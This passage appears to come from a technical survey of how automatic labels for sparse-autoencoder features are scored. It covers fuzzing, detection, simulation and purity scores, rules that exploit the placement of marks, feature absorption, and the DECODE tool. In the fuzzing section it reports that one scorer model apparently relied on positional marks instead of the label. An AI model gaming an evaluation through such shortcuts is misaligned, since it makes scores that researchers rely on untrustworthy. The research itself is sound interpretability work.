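$P$ is the number of passages that express the concept, and the sum runs over the ranks $k$ at which those passages appear. If five passages are ranked from strongest activation to weakest, and the first, second and fourth express the concept, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.92. Unrelated passages near the top of the ranking lower the score.

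A high purity score means that the passages that activate a feature most strongly fit its label, but the label may still be too broad. In a collection of English passages, the label "English text" would get a perfect score for any feature because it fits every passage.

| Score | What the scorer does | Calculation | Value at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts an activation for each token | Pearson correlation | 0 |
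| Detection | picks the passages that activate the feature | balanced accuracy or AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | judges whether the marked tokens fit the label | balanced accuracy or AUC | 0.5 |
| Purity | rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept | average precision | about the share of passages that express it |

Paulo and colleagues also tried two other scores. Surprisal measures how much a label helps a language model predict the text of a passage, and checks whether it helps more for active passages than for inactive ones. Embedding uses a small model to turn the label and the passages into vectors and checks whether the active passages lie closer to the label. It costs only about 50 dollars per 100,000 features. (A further score, intervention scoring, compares a label with the effect of changing the feature, so it belongs with a different kind of test.)

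To check these scores against human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate on a four-point scale how well 81 labels fitted individual passages. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. The first three correlations are decent for tests that need so little compute. But someone rating one passage at a time has little chance to notice if the label also fits thousands of passages where the feature is inactive.

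### A loose label with a good score

Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A label that covers every "stop" gets a high simulation score for this unit. The label has good recall, meaning that it covers most of the tokens where the unit is active, but poor precision, because the unit is inactive on most of the tokens it covers. They expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow, since the features become rarer and more specific.

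Suppose a feature is active only on the word "stop" after a negation. In a million tokens, "stop" appears 100 times, 5 of them after a negation. The label "the word 'stop'" matches all 5 active tokens, but also 95 of the 999,995 inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy over the whole text would be 0.99995, and its precision would be 5%.

A real test would be even less likely to expose the mistake. Ten random 32-token passages contain 320 tokens in total, so the chance that any of them includes a "stop" is about 3%. In the other 97% of tests, the scorer rejects all the random passages and accepts all the active ones, so the label gets a perfect score.

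The same arithmetic applies to any rare feature. If $d$ is the feature's density, $r$ the share of active tokens that the scorer catches, and $f$ the share of inactive tokens that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,r}{d\,r + (1-d)\,f}$$

Feature 26625 of Llama Scope is active on 0.041% of tokens (its density). Suppose a scorer with a good label caught 85% of the active tokens and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.90, which most people would take as a sign of a good label. But a million tokens of ordinary text contain about 410 active tokens and 999,590 inactive ones. The scorer would flag about 349 of the active tokens and 49,980 of the inactive ones, so only 0.7% of the flagged tokens would be active.

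The label does better when we count whole passages. At this density, at most 1.3% of 32-token passages contain an active token. With the same rates, up to 18% of the flagged passages would contain one, which is still far lower than a reader would expect from a score of 0.90.

For half of the flagged tokens to be active, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 2,900. Being reasonably sure of a rate that low would require testing about 8,600 random inactive tokens without a single false alarm. For a rarer feature, such as feature 12 in the same dictionary, which is active on one token in 100,000, the test would require about 350,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues call precision extremely expensive to measure when GPT-4 has to simulate the feature.

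Neuron to Graph uses less compute by replacing the English label with token patterns that a program can check. The program takes a passage that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more. It then swaps individual tokens for padding and turns the ones that don't matter into wildcards. For the "stop" unit, this should yield patterns like "don't stop" and "can't stop" instead of "stop". Checking the patterns takes little enough compute that the program can measure both precision and recall. The patterns for one GPT-2 feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while those for another had 0.06 and 0.05. However, token patterns can't describe a topic or a tone, so this method doesn't help with most of the features that people find interesting.

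The other cheap remedy is to choose inactive passages that resemble the active ones, as Ma and colleagues do.

A label can also be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the passages that activate a feature most strongly are better at ruling out inactive text but miss more of the weaker activations. They could detect this because they tested labels on ten active passages from each tenth of the feature's activations. Many tests use only the strongest passages, so they would not detect it.

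### How much the scores depend on the set-up

Even if a score measures the right thing, it ought to come out roughly the same when someone repeats the test. van der Ben and colleagues checked this for all four scores. They used SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They then varied one part of the procedure at a time:

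- the text collection: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the random draw: five different sets of 10 passages from each feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: each label and three paraphrases of it

Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

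The numerator is the variance between features, and the second term in the denominator is the variance of a single feature's score across runs. A value of 1 means that each feature gets the same score in every run, while a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues call values under 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good. In each cell below, the first figure is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

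| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The wording of a label has little effect on its simulation and detection scores, but all the scores depend heavily on the text collection and on which passages are randomly drawn from it. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical labels and a detection score of 0.65, while the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the labels were so similar, most of that difference must have come from the passages used for scoring.

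So researchers can't check whether a score is stable by comparing the labels. Conversely, another Pythia feature's simulation scores stayed fairly close even though its label was about biological pathogens when generated from ordinary text and about computer viruses when generated from GitHub code.

Some of the low figures need checking. The average simulation score over all the Pythia features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, and it followed almost the same pattern across the five draws on Apertus. An average over 150 or more features should not move that much if each feature's score varied independently between draws. Something common to all the features in a draw probably changed, and that alone would push the ICC for draws towards zero. The simulation prompt also asks for one number per text, although the paper describes predictions for each token, so the result may not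 carry over to the original method.

The fuzzing figures are also weaker evidence against fuzzing than they seem. The average fuzzing score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, barely above chance. If the test hardly worked for any feature in this set-up, there was little difference between features to measure, and the ICC was bound to be low. Van der Ben and colleagues sensibly conclude that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone, but their experiment doesn't refute the closer match with human ratings that Paulo and colleagues found.

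### Rankings of features

People often use scores to pick out the features with the best labels, for steering or for a closer look. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws. They divided the overlap of two such lists by the overlap expected from random lists:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J}{k/(2N-k)}$$

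$A$ and $B$ are the two lists, $k$ is their length and $N$ is the number of features. Chance would produce a lift of 1. With 239 Pythia features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average.

Between draws, the lift for simulation was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, compared with 2.1 and 1.0 for detection and 1.7 and 2.2 for purity. A feature's place in the top ten by these scores was therefore mostly luck. A shift common to all features can't explain this, because it would leave their order unchanged. Fuzzing had higher lifts, 6.2 and 4.5, but even these mean that the lists shared only two or three features out of ten. When only the wording of the labels changed, the lists for detection shared about nine.

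Ties probably explain part of the result for detection. With ten active and ten inactive passages, the score can only change in steps of 0.05, and the scores in this experiment typically differed by about that much. Many features must have had the same score, so chance would decide which of them made the list. More test passages would make ties less common.

### Comparisons between SAEs

Papers that propose a new SAE design often report that its features get better label scores. For each model, Van der Ben and colleagues trained or downloaded a standard SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, in which smaller parts of the dictionary must also work on their own. They estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the design and how much from the four choices in the procedure.

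The design accounted for 0 to 3% in seven of the eight combinations of score and model. The exception was detection on Apertus, where the paper's table gives 15% and its text gives 11%. The text collection and the random draw together accounted for 37 to 88%. The five shares total about 100%, so they leave out the ordinary differences between features.

Some of this variation is real. Van der Ben and colleagues stress that a feature scoring well on the Pile and badly on Wikipedia may be specific to a kind of text that Wikipedia lacks. A good label should mention that, but the drop in score would not be an error. They argue that this can't explain all of the variation, because the scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which they class as general web text. The argument has some force, although the Pile contains a good deal besides web pages.

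They also used a single scorer and one layer per model, and don't claim their result holds for every SAE. The result shows only that a small difference in scores from one collection and one draw isn't evidence of a better design, not that all designs are equally good.

An average score over many features varies much less than a single feature's score. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, scores the labels of 1,000 randomly chosen features by detection. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this test five times with different random seeds on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that if two SAEs are tested once each, their scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. This threshold accounts for random variation between runs, but not for the effect of changing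 the explainer or text collection.

Repeatable label scores are of limited use if they are about the same for every SAE being compared. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs and saved copies throughout training. The differences in label score between the SAEs were 1.8 times as large as the fluctuations from one copy to the next, compared with 14 times for reconstruction error. Among four very similar SAEs, each trained from three seeds, the choice of SAE accounted for 16% of the variance in label scores.

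Chanin also shuffled the decoder of an SAE, so that every feature kept its activations but got another feature's direction. The label score stayed at 0.790, because neither the explainer nor the scorer uses the direction. A high label score is therefore no evidence about a feature's direction. An SAE with random weights and the same sparsity still scored 0.694.

### Good scores without reading the label

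Repeating a test can't reveal a flaw that affects every run. Chen looked for such a flaw by asking how well a simple rule could do without using the label or the text.

The main experiment used 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The language models that did the original scoring averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counts the marked tokens in each passage reached 0.969.

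The marks reveal whether a passage is active because the software places them differently in active and inactive passages. In an active passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest one. An inactive passage has no active tokens, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions. That number is the average count of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up. The count includes tokens below the 0.3 cut-off, which aren't marked in active passages, so inactive passages tend to have more marks.

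Suppose each active passage has three active tokens, with activations of 10, 2 and 1. The cut-off is 3, so only the first token gets a mark. The average count of active tokens is three, so every inactive passage gets three marks. Anyone who knows this can answer "yes" to one mark and "no" to three, whatever the label is. In the real runs, active passages had 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones had 3.6. In the run for feature 24047, every active passage had one mark and every inactive passage had two, so answering by the number of marks got all 25 right.

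Chen gives the rule the number of marks in the inactive passages, which is an unfair advantage because the language models didn't have that information. A second rule doesn't use that number. It answers "yes" to any passage with fewer marks than the highest count in the run, and it scored 0.905. Chen had found this rule by looking at the data, so the fairer test was on 500 new features, with the rule and the analysis fixed in advance. The rule scored 0.902 on that test, and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the results were too uncertain to show which did better.

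The position of the marks is a second clue. Neuronpedia cuts these passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91% of active passages. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979. The current version of delphi always marks the same position in inactive passages, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. SAEBench avoids this problem because its detection test shows passages without marks.

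Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the public code. The version the site ran is unknown, but the rebuilt procedure reproduces the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs.

### Whether the scorers used the clues

Chen found some evidence that one of the two scorers used this clue. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was under 4 points and could be due to chance. The number of marks didn't seem to affect either model's judgments.

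The more direct test was to remove the clues and score the labels again. If inactive passages get their marks from the same distribution as active ones, no rule based on marks alone can beat chance. In general, for any such rule $g$,

$$\text{BA}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of marks, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. On the corrected passages, the counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499. Llama's balanced accuracy was 0.861 before the correction and changed by only 0.001, so Llama was presumably using the label. Chen also rescored a published comparison of a smaller and a larger dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, and the gap between them hardly changed.

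Chen says the results do not show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. A test planned in advance found no proof that the clues changed the order of features, but the test was weak. It covered 49 features, and when Chen planted a clue in real data, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

The experiment does undermine the habit of treating 0.84 as a good score in itself. If a rule that ignores the label can reach 0.97 on the same passages, we can't distinguish a good label from a bad one by the score alone. Chen's standard is that the scorer should beat the best rule that doesn't read the label, and should stop beating it when given another feature's label.

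A commercial model called Jev passed a similar test of simulation. Chen cut 64-token passages around the activations of 49 GPT-2 features so that the peak could fall anywhere in the passage, and added some random passages. The average correlation between Jev's predicted activations and the actual ones was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models therefore got information from the labels that no position rule could have supplied.

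Jev had scored higher, at 0.478, on Neuronpedia's own 17-token passages. When Chen varied length and centring separately, shorter passages raised the score by 0.084 and centring made no real difference. Simulation scores from passages of different lengths are therefore not comparable, even with the same scorer and the same labels.

Simulation has a further weakness when the test set mixes strong passages with random ones. A scorer can get much of the correlation simply by recognising which passages are the strong ones. Chen separates the two parts:

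$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat{B})}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{B\hat{B}}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ measures how well the predictions match the variation within passages, and $r_{\text{between}}$ measures how well they match the passages' average levels. $B$ is the share of variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat{B}$ is the same share for the predictions. For 400 neurons from the data that Bills and colleagues released, a predictor given only each passage's true average would score 0.288. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Recognising the right passages is a legitimate use of a label, but you can't tell from a single correlation whether the label also picks out the right tokens.

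### What to report with a score

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check that anyone can run before comparing scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one thing, preferably the random draw because that takes the fewest resources. If the ICC is below 0.5, or the lift of the top-ranked features is below 2, the scores are too unstable to support a comparison without further work. They also ask every paper to state the text collection, how many active passages it used and how it chose them, the number of draws, the exact explainer, and at least one measure of stability. Passing the check is a minimum condition, and they say explicitly that it doesn't make the score valid.

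Chen's four checks concern the test passages:

- Report the best rule that doesn't read the label next to every score.
- Cut passages at random positions, and keep the marker that opens the text when computing activations. (Without it, recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's passages had a median correlation of only 0.08 with the stored ones.)
- Give inactive passages marks from the same distribution as active ones.
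- For simulation, report the part of the score that comes from within passages.

The two sets of checks catch different faults. Repeating the test won't reveal a clue that is present in every run, because such a clue doesn't make the scores less stable. Removing the clues doesn't guarantee stable scores either, since the result can still change from draw to draw. Neither set would catch the label "the word 'stop'", which can get the same high score in draw after draw, even on a test where the scorer has to read the label.

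## When the feature itself is not one concept

The label "the word 'stop'" is wrong for EleutherAI's feature, but a careful reader can find a better one. Some features have no better label, because the tokens on which they are active don't form anything that a short phrase could name. A reader can't tell from a poor score which of these two problems they have.

The clearest case is a polysemantic feature, one that responds to several unrelated things. Feature 62551 may be an example, since it responds to Redbubble shops, a release note and an Indian bandit. An accurate label for it would be a list, which might grow with each new passage.

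Prompts that seem unrelated can still share an effect on the model's output, though. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. No label based on topic would cover both, but the program is called John the Ripper, and in both prompts the neuron pushes the model towards the answer "John". An existing automatic description, based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention the name. An SAE feature could also have a consistent effect on the output across varied prompts, so it makes sense to check which tokens it promotes before giving up on a label.

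### Splitting

A feature can also cover only part of a concept. In a wider dictionary, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. This happened with the tourist attractions and the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it with the first letter of a token, a property that a program can check. They mostly used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. In one SAE at the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found two features for the letter L. Feature 7112 responds to tokens starting with a lowercase l, and feature 7657 to those starting with a capital L.

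To detect splits automatically, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise a letter from the activation of the best single feature, then from the best two, and so on. They judged each probe by its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Adding the second feature clearly raised the F1 score for L but made little difference for N, where one feature seems to be enough. Chanin and colleagues count any increase above 0.03 as a split, and they found more splits in sparser SAEs.

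A reader who notices a split like this can still give the feature a short, accurate label, such as "tokens starting with lowercase l". The mistake would be to label feature 7112 "the letter L" and assume that the dictionary has no other feature for that letter.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature is still there but has gaps. At layer 3 of the same model, feature 6510 appears to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt full of S-words, it is active on every one except "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, is active there instead. The model can still spell "short", and a probe trained on the full activation vectors detects the S.

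Feature 1085 carries the missing information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as large as feature 6510's would normally be, so it adds about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 normally would. Chanin and colleagues checked this by setting features to zero, one at a time, and measuring how strongly the model still preferred the right first letter. Setting feature 1085 to zero had by far the largest effect, and the effect disappeared when they removed the S component from the feature's direction beforehand.

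The SAE's loss explains why this happens. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $h$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. At most S-words the vector contains $s$ alone, and at "short" it is $s + h$. (Real vectors contain much else, which doesn't matter here.) Two dictionaries can rebuild all of these vectors perfectly:

| Dictionary | Feature directions | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
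|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $s$ and $h$ | both, at strength 1 | 2λ |
| Absorbed | $s$ and $(s+h)/\sqrt{2}$ | only the second, at strength 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The geometry is the same as in the earlier two-dimensional example. If the penalty counts active features instead, the gap is wider, because the penalty is λ with absorption and 2λ without it. Absorption doesn't increase the loss on other inputs, because "short" always starts with S, so the SAE never has to reconstruct $h$ without $s$.

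In the absorbed dictionary, the encoder row of the general feature has to give 1 on $s$ and 0 on $s + h$. The row $s - h$ does this, so the feature is now active on tokens that start with S, except "short". Its decoder column is still $s$, so anything on the feature page that comes from the decoder, such as the promoted tokens, will fit the label "starts with S".

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They built vectors from four known directions in a 50-dimensional space, the first present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the four appeared independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. They then made the second direction appear only together with the first, still 5% of the time. The first feature stopped activating whenever the second direction was present, and the second feature's direction became a mixture of the first two directions.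 The other two features still recovered their directions perfectly.

### Exceptions the reader never sees

The problem is hard to see on feature 6510's page. The page shows passages where the feature is active, and the shaded tokens all start with S. Some of these passages may well contain "short" as an unshaded token, but few people read the unshaded tokens.

The usual scores are not much better at revealing the gap. In a detection test, a passage with "short" counts against the label only if the software drew it as an inactive passage, so it must contain no other S-word that activates the feature. Few 32-token passages meet that condition. An explainer shown only active passages is also unlikely to mention the exception.

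A reader can find such gaps by typing words that fit the label into a test box and looking for any that don't activate the feature. If the first word they try is "short", they might wrongly reject the label "starts with S", which is right for most S-words. The accurate label is "starts with S, except 'short' and any other words that narrower features have absorbed", and listing all those words could make it long. Checking which other features are active on the failed word helps to tell a gap from a wrong label.

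The gaps matter more if someone uses a feature as a detector. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deception as behaviours that people would want a feature to detect in every case. If a dictionary had a feature for dishonesty and a narrower one for flattery, the dishonesty feature might be inactive on flattering lies, even though its top examples would still be convincing.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and a few they had trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. No SAE matched an ordinary probe at identifying first letters, and changing the sparsity didn't solve the problem. When few features were active per token, the first-letter features were usually right when active but missed many cases, while allowing more active features caught more cases but also produced more false positives.

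This measure probably underestimates how common absorption is. It counts a token only if the general features are completely inactive and a single other feature has a much larger effect on the spelling than the rest. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later token. First letters are also an unusual subject, chosen because the right answers are known, so absorption may be more or less common for tone or topic.

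### Training against absorption

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, blame the fact that the usual sparsity rules consider one token at a time. They add a term to the loss that considers a whole batch of tokens. For each feature $i$ it takes the feature $j$ with the most similar direction and adds

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|z_i\| + \|z_j\|\big)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or 0 if that is negative) and $\|z_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of feature $i$'s squared activations over the batch.

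In a batch of 100 S-words, one of which is "short", separate features have norms of √100 and √1, which add up to 11. With absorption, the norms are √99 and √2, which add up to about 11.4. The ordinary penalty favours absorption because it is 100.4λ with absorption and 101λ with separate features. The new term favours separate features, and the factor $\rho^2$ strengthens this effect because it is 0 for directions at right angles and 0.5 for the absorbed pair. The norms stop helping if "short" makes up half or more of all S-words, so the method works best when each exception is rare. In a test on a trained SAE, the condition that Jin and colleagues' theory requires held for 88% of the absorbed pairs.

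They tried the method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and five training runs:

| SAE | Absorption score | Features per letter | Label score | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.931 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.931 | 0.960 |

Absorption fell by about two thirds. The improvement in splitting is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. On Llama 3 8B, in a single run, C²R reduced the absorption score from 0.147 to 0.041. More training text alone didn't help. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE trained on a billion tokens instead of 500 million still scored 0.215.

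All three SAEs have the same label scores, even though one has about five times as much absorption as another. A high average label score is therefore not evidence that a dictionary's general features have no exceptions.

Jin and colleagues warn that their term might also merge distinct concepts whose directions are fairly similar. Most public SAEs predate the method, so people interpreting their features still have to look for gaps themselves.

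### Features that disappear under paraphrase

In a TopK SAE, a feature can also go missing because a small change in the text pushes it below the cut-off, even though what it responds to is still there.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and measured sensitivity, the share of features active on a text that stay active on its paraphrase. Rare features had a sensitivity of 0.650 in an SAE with 3,072 features and $k = 32$, and 0.585 in one with 12,288 features and $k = 128$. Features active at least half the time had a sensitivity above 0.95 in both.

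Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$ to find out whether width or $k$ was responsible. Rare-feature sensitivity, averaged over the widths, fell from 0.645 at $k = 32$ to 0.497 at $k = 128$, a drop of 14.8 percentage points. It varied by only 1.9 points between widths when averaged over $k$. Reconstruction improved as $k$ grew, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction alone would make the rare features less dependable.

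The widest dictionary may be an exception to the pattern in the averages. It averaged 0.570 over all three values of $k$, but its reported result at $k = 128$ is 0.585. The figures come from partly different sets of runs, but they suggest that a larger $k$ did most of its harm in the narrower dictionaries and little in the widest.

The evidence for the mechanism is stronger. Paraphrasing deactivated 94% of the active features closest to the cut-off, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One feature ranked 128th, just inside the cut-off, and fell to 155th when the researchers reworded the sentence without changing its meaning.

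Some dropouts are correct. A feature for "stop" after a negation should become inactive if the paraphrase says "cease", and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that rare features may legitimately encode wording. They also average the vectors of a whole text into one before checking which features are active, whereas a feature page shows single tokens. Their "rare" features are active 0.5 to 5% of the time, and they excluded anything rarer from these averages, which would rule out a feature like 26625, whose density is 0.041%.

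Still, the result suggests an easy check. If a label names a meaning, such as "complaints about late deliveries", a reader can reword an activating passage a few times and see whether the feature stays active. If it doesn't, the feature may depend on the wording rather than the meaning. It may also have been close to the cut-off already, which the reader can roughly judge from its activation on the original passage.

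Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs to keep each active feature ranked above its closest competitors in the paraphrase. On texts they hadn't used to develop the method, this raised rare-feature sensitivity in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction. It helped slightly in Qwen2.5 1.5B but not in Gemma 2 9B, where fewer examples were near the cut-off to begin with, so there was less to repair.

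### Random seeds and basic units

SAE training starts from random weights, and the resulting features depend partly on those weights. In another 2025 paper, Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed and found that many features in one had no close match in another. If the features were simply there to be found, the SAEs should have ended up with the same ones.

A feature's boundaries can be arbitrary even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a model represents the day of the year as a direction on a circle, and a dictionary has 12 features for it. Rotating all 12 directions by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so their final positions depend on the random seed. One run might learn features that match the calendar months, while another learns features that run from the middle of one month to the middle of the next. "March" and "mid-March to mid-April" could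 both be accurate labels, but only "March" would look like a discovery about the model.

Jin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs from five seeds and got nearly the same reconstruction score each time, with label scores that were also close. These scores are averages over whole dictionaries, so they would look the same even if every run had learned different features. Finding out whether a particular feature depends on the seed requires searching an SAE trained from another seed for a feature that has a similar direction and is active on the same text.

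Choosing a different dictionary size doesn't settle which features are basic. A wider dictionary splits features into more specific ones, and even those may be divisible. Chanin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bussmann and others trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. "Einstein" may still be a good label for that feature, but it can't support the claim that the model has an indivisible unit for Einstein.

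### Diagnosing features with DECODE

A reader who finds a bad label on a feature page would like to know whether to rewrite the label or distrust the feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool for making this distinction across a whole dictionary. It places each feature in one of five categories. Three experts used it on 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with these results:

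| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | the labels fit the activating passages | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed Syntax | the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed Context | the labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy Activation | the passages have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
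| Incoherent Splitting | two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Better labels could fix the problems in the two "Missed" categories, but not Noisy Activation or Incoherent Splitting, which are faults of the SAE.

The expert first compares pairs of features with similar directions, reading their activating passages side by side. The expert then looks at one feature at a time and decides whether its labels fit. Finally, for each feature whose labels don't fit, the expert tries to work out what went wrong.

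Kim and colleagues have no correct labels to compare with, so they use agreement as a substitute. Each feature has labels from three explainers: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The software cuts the labels into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and computes

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{E_k - 1}{2}\,W_k$$

$E_k$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the phrases in that group. Each explainer's phrases share a weight of 1. If each label is a single phrase and only two of the three explainers agree, their group contributes ½ × 2 = 1, the third label contributes nothing, and $S$ is 1/3. If all three agree, $S$ is 1. The expert also sees fuzzing, detection and embedding scores for each label, in case the explainers agree on a wrong label.

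Comparing pairs of features can expose faults that no single feature page would show. Feature 13143 is active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Feature 13256 is active only on "state". Each has a reasonable label, but feature 13143 seems to cover every "sta" word except "state", much as feature 6510 misses "short".

The experts found very few such pairs, which seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues finding absorption everywhere. The tool's screening step probably explains part of the difference. By default, a feature reaches the expert only if it has a neighbour whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. Feature 1085's similarity to the S direction was 0.12, so the expert would probably never see a pair like "starts with S" and "short".

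Nearly half of the features in the dictionary were classified as Noisy Activation, but that figure is rough because each expert spent only about two hours on manual work and gave a final category to about 90 to 110 features. A simple classifier trained on their judgements labelled the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the resulting labels against a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

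| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds on the scores, without an expert | 0.36 |
| One expert's full results | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert's manual judgements only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert's automatic labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The automatic labels were poor, although the reference set contained many hard cases and macro-F1 weights rare and common categories equally. The combined result is better mainly because the three experts together had looked at all 233 features by hand, and it is still only 0.62 against one researcher's opinion. The category totals support the broad conclusion that features without a clear pattern were a much bigger problem here than explainer mistakes, but they are too unreliable to justify rejecting any particular feature.

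Compared with score thresholds, human reading helped most with noisy features. The experts recognised 67 to 87% of those in the reference set, while the thresholds identified only 10% and classed 58% as well explained. A label can apparently score well even when a person sees no pattern in the feature.

Agreement among explainers can mislead as well. One expert usually read the explainers' shared phrases before the passages and later had to reverse three judgements. For feature 10361, the shared phrase was "missing". The expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels, but changed the verdict after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The other two experts formed their own view from the passages first, as Kim and colleagues recommend, and didn't have this problem.

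### The dispute over single neurons

These faults are all in the SAE, a second network that researchers train on top of the model. In 2026, several groups argued that the model's own neurons might be readable after all. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) made a much stronger claim.

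Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also co-wrote the 2023 paper in which GPT-4 labelled GPT-2's neurons with little success. The new essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In this view, most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's main job branches into related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated.

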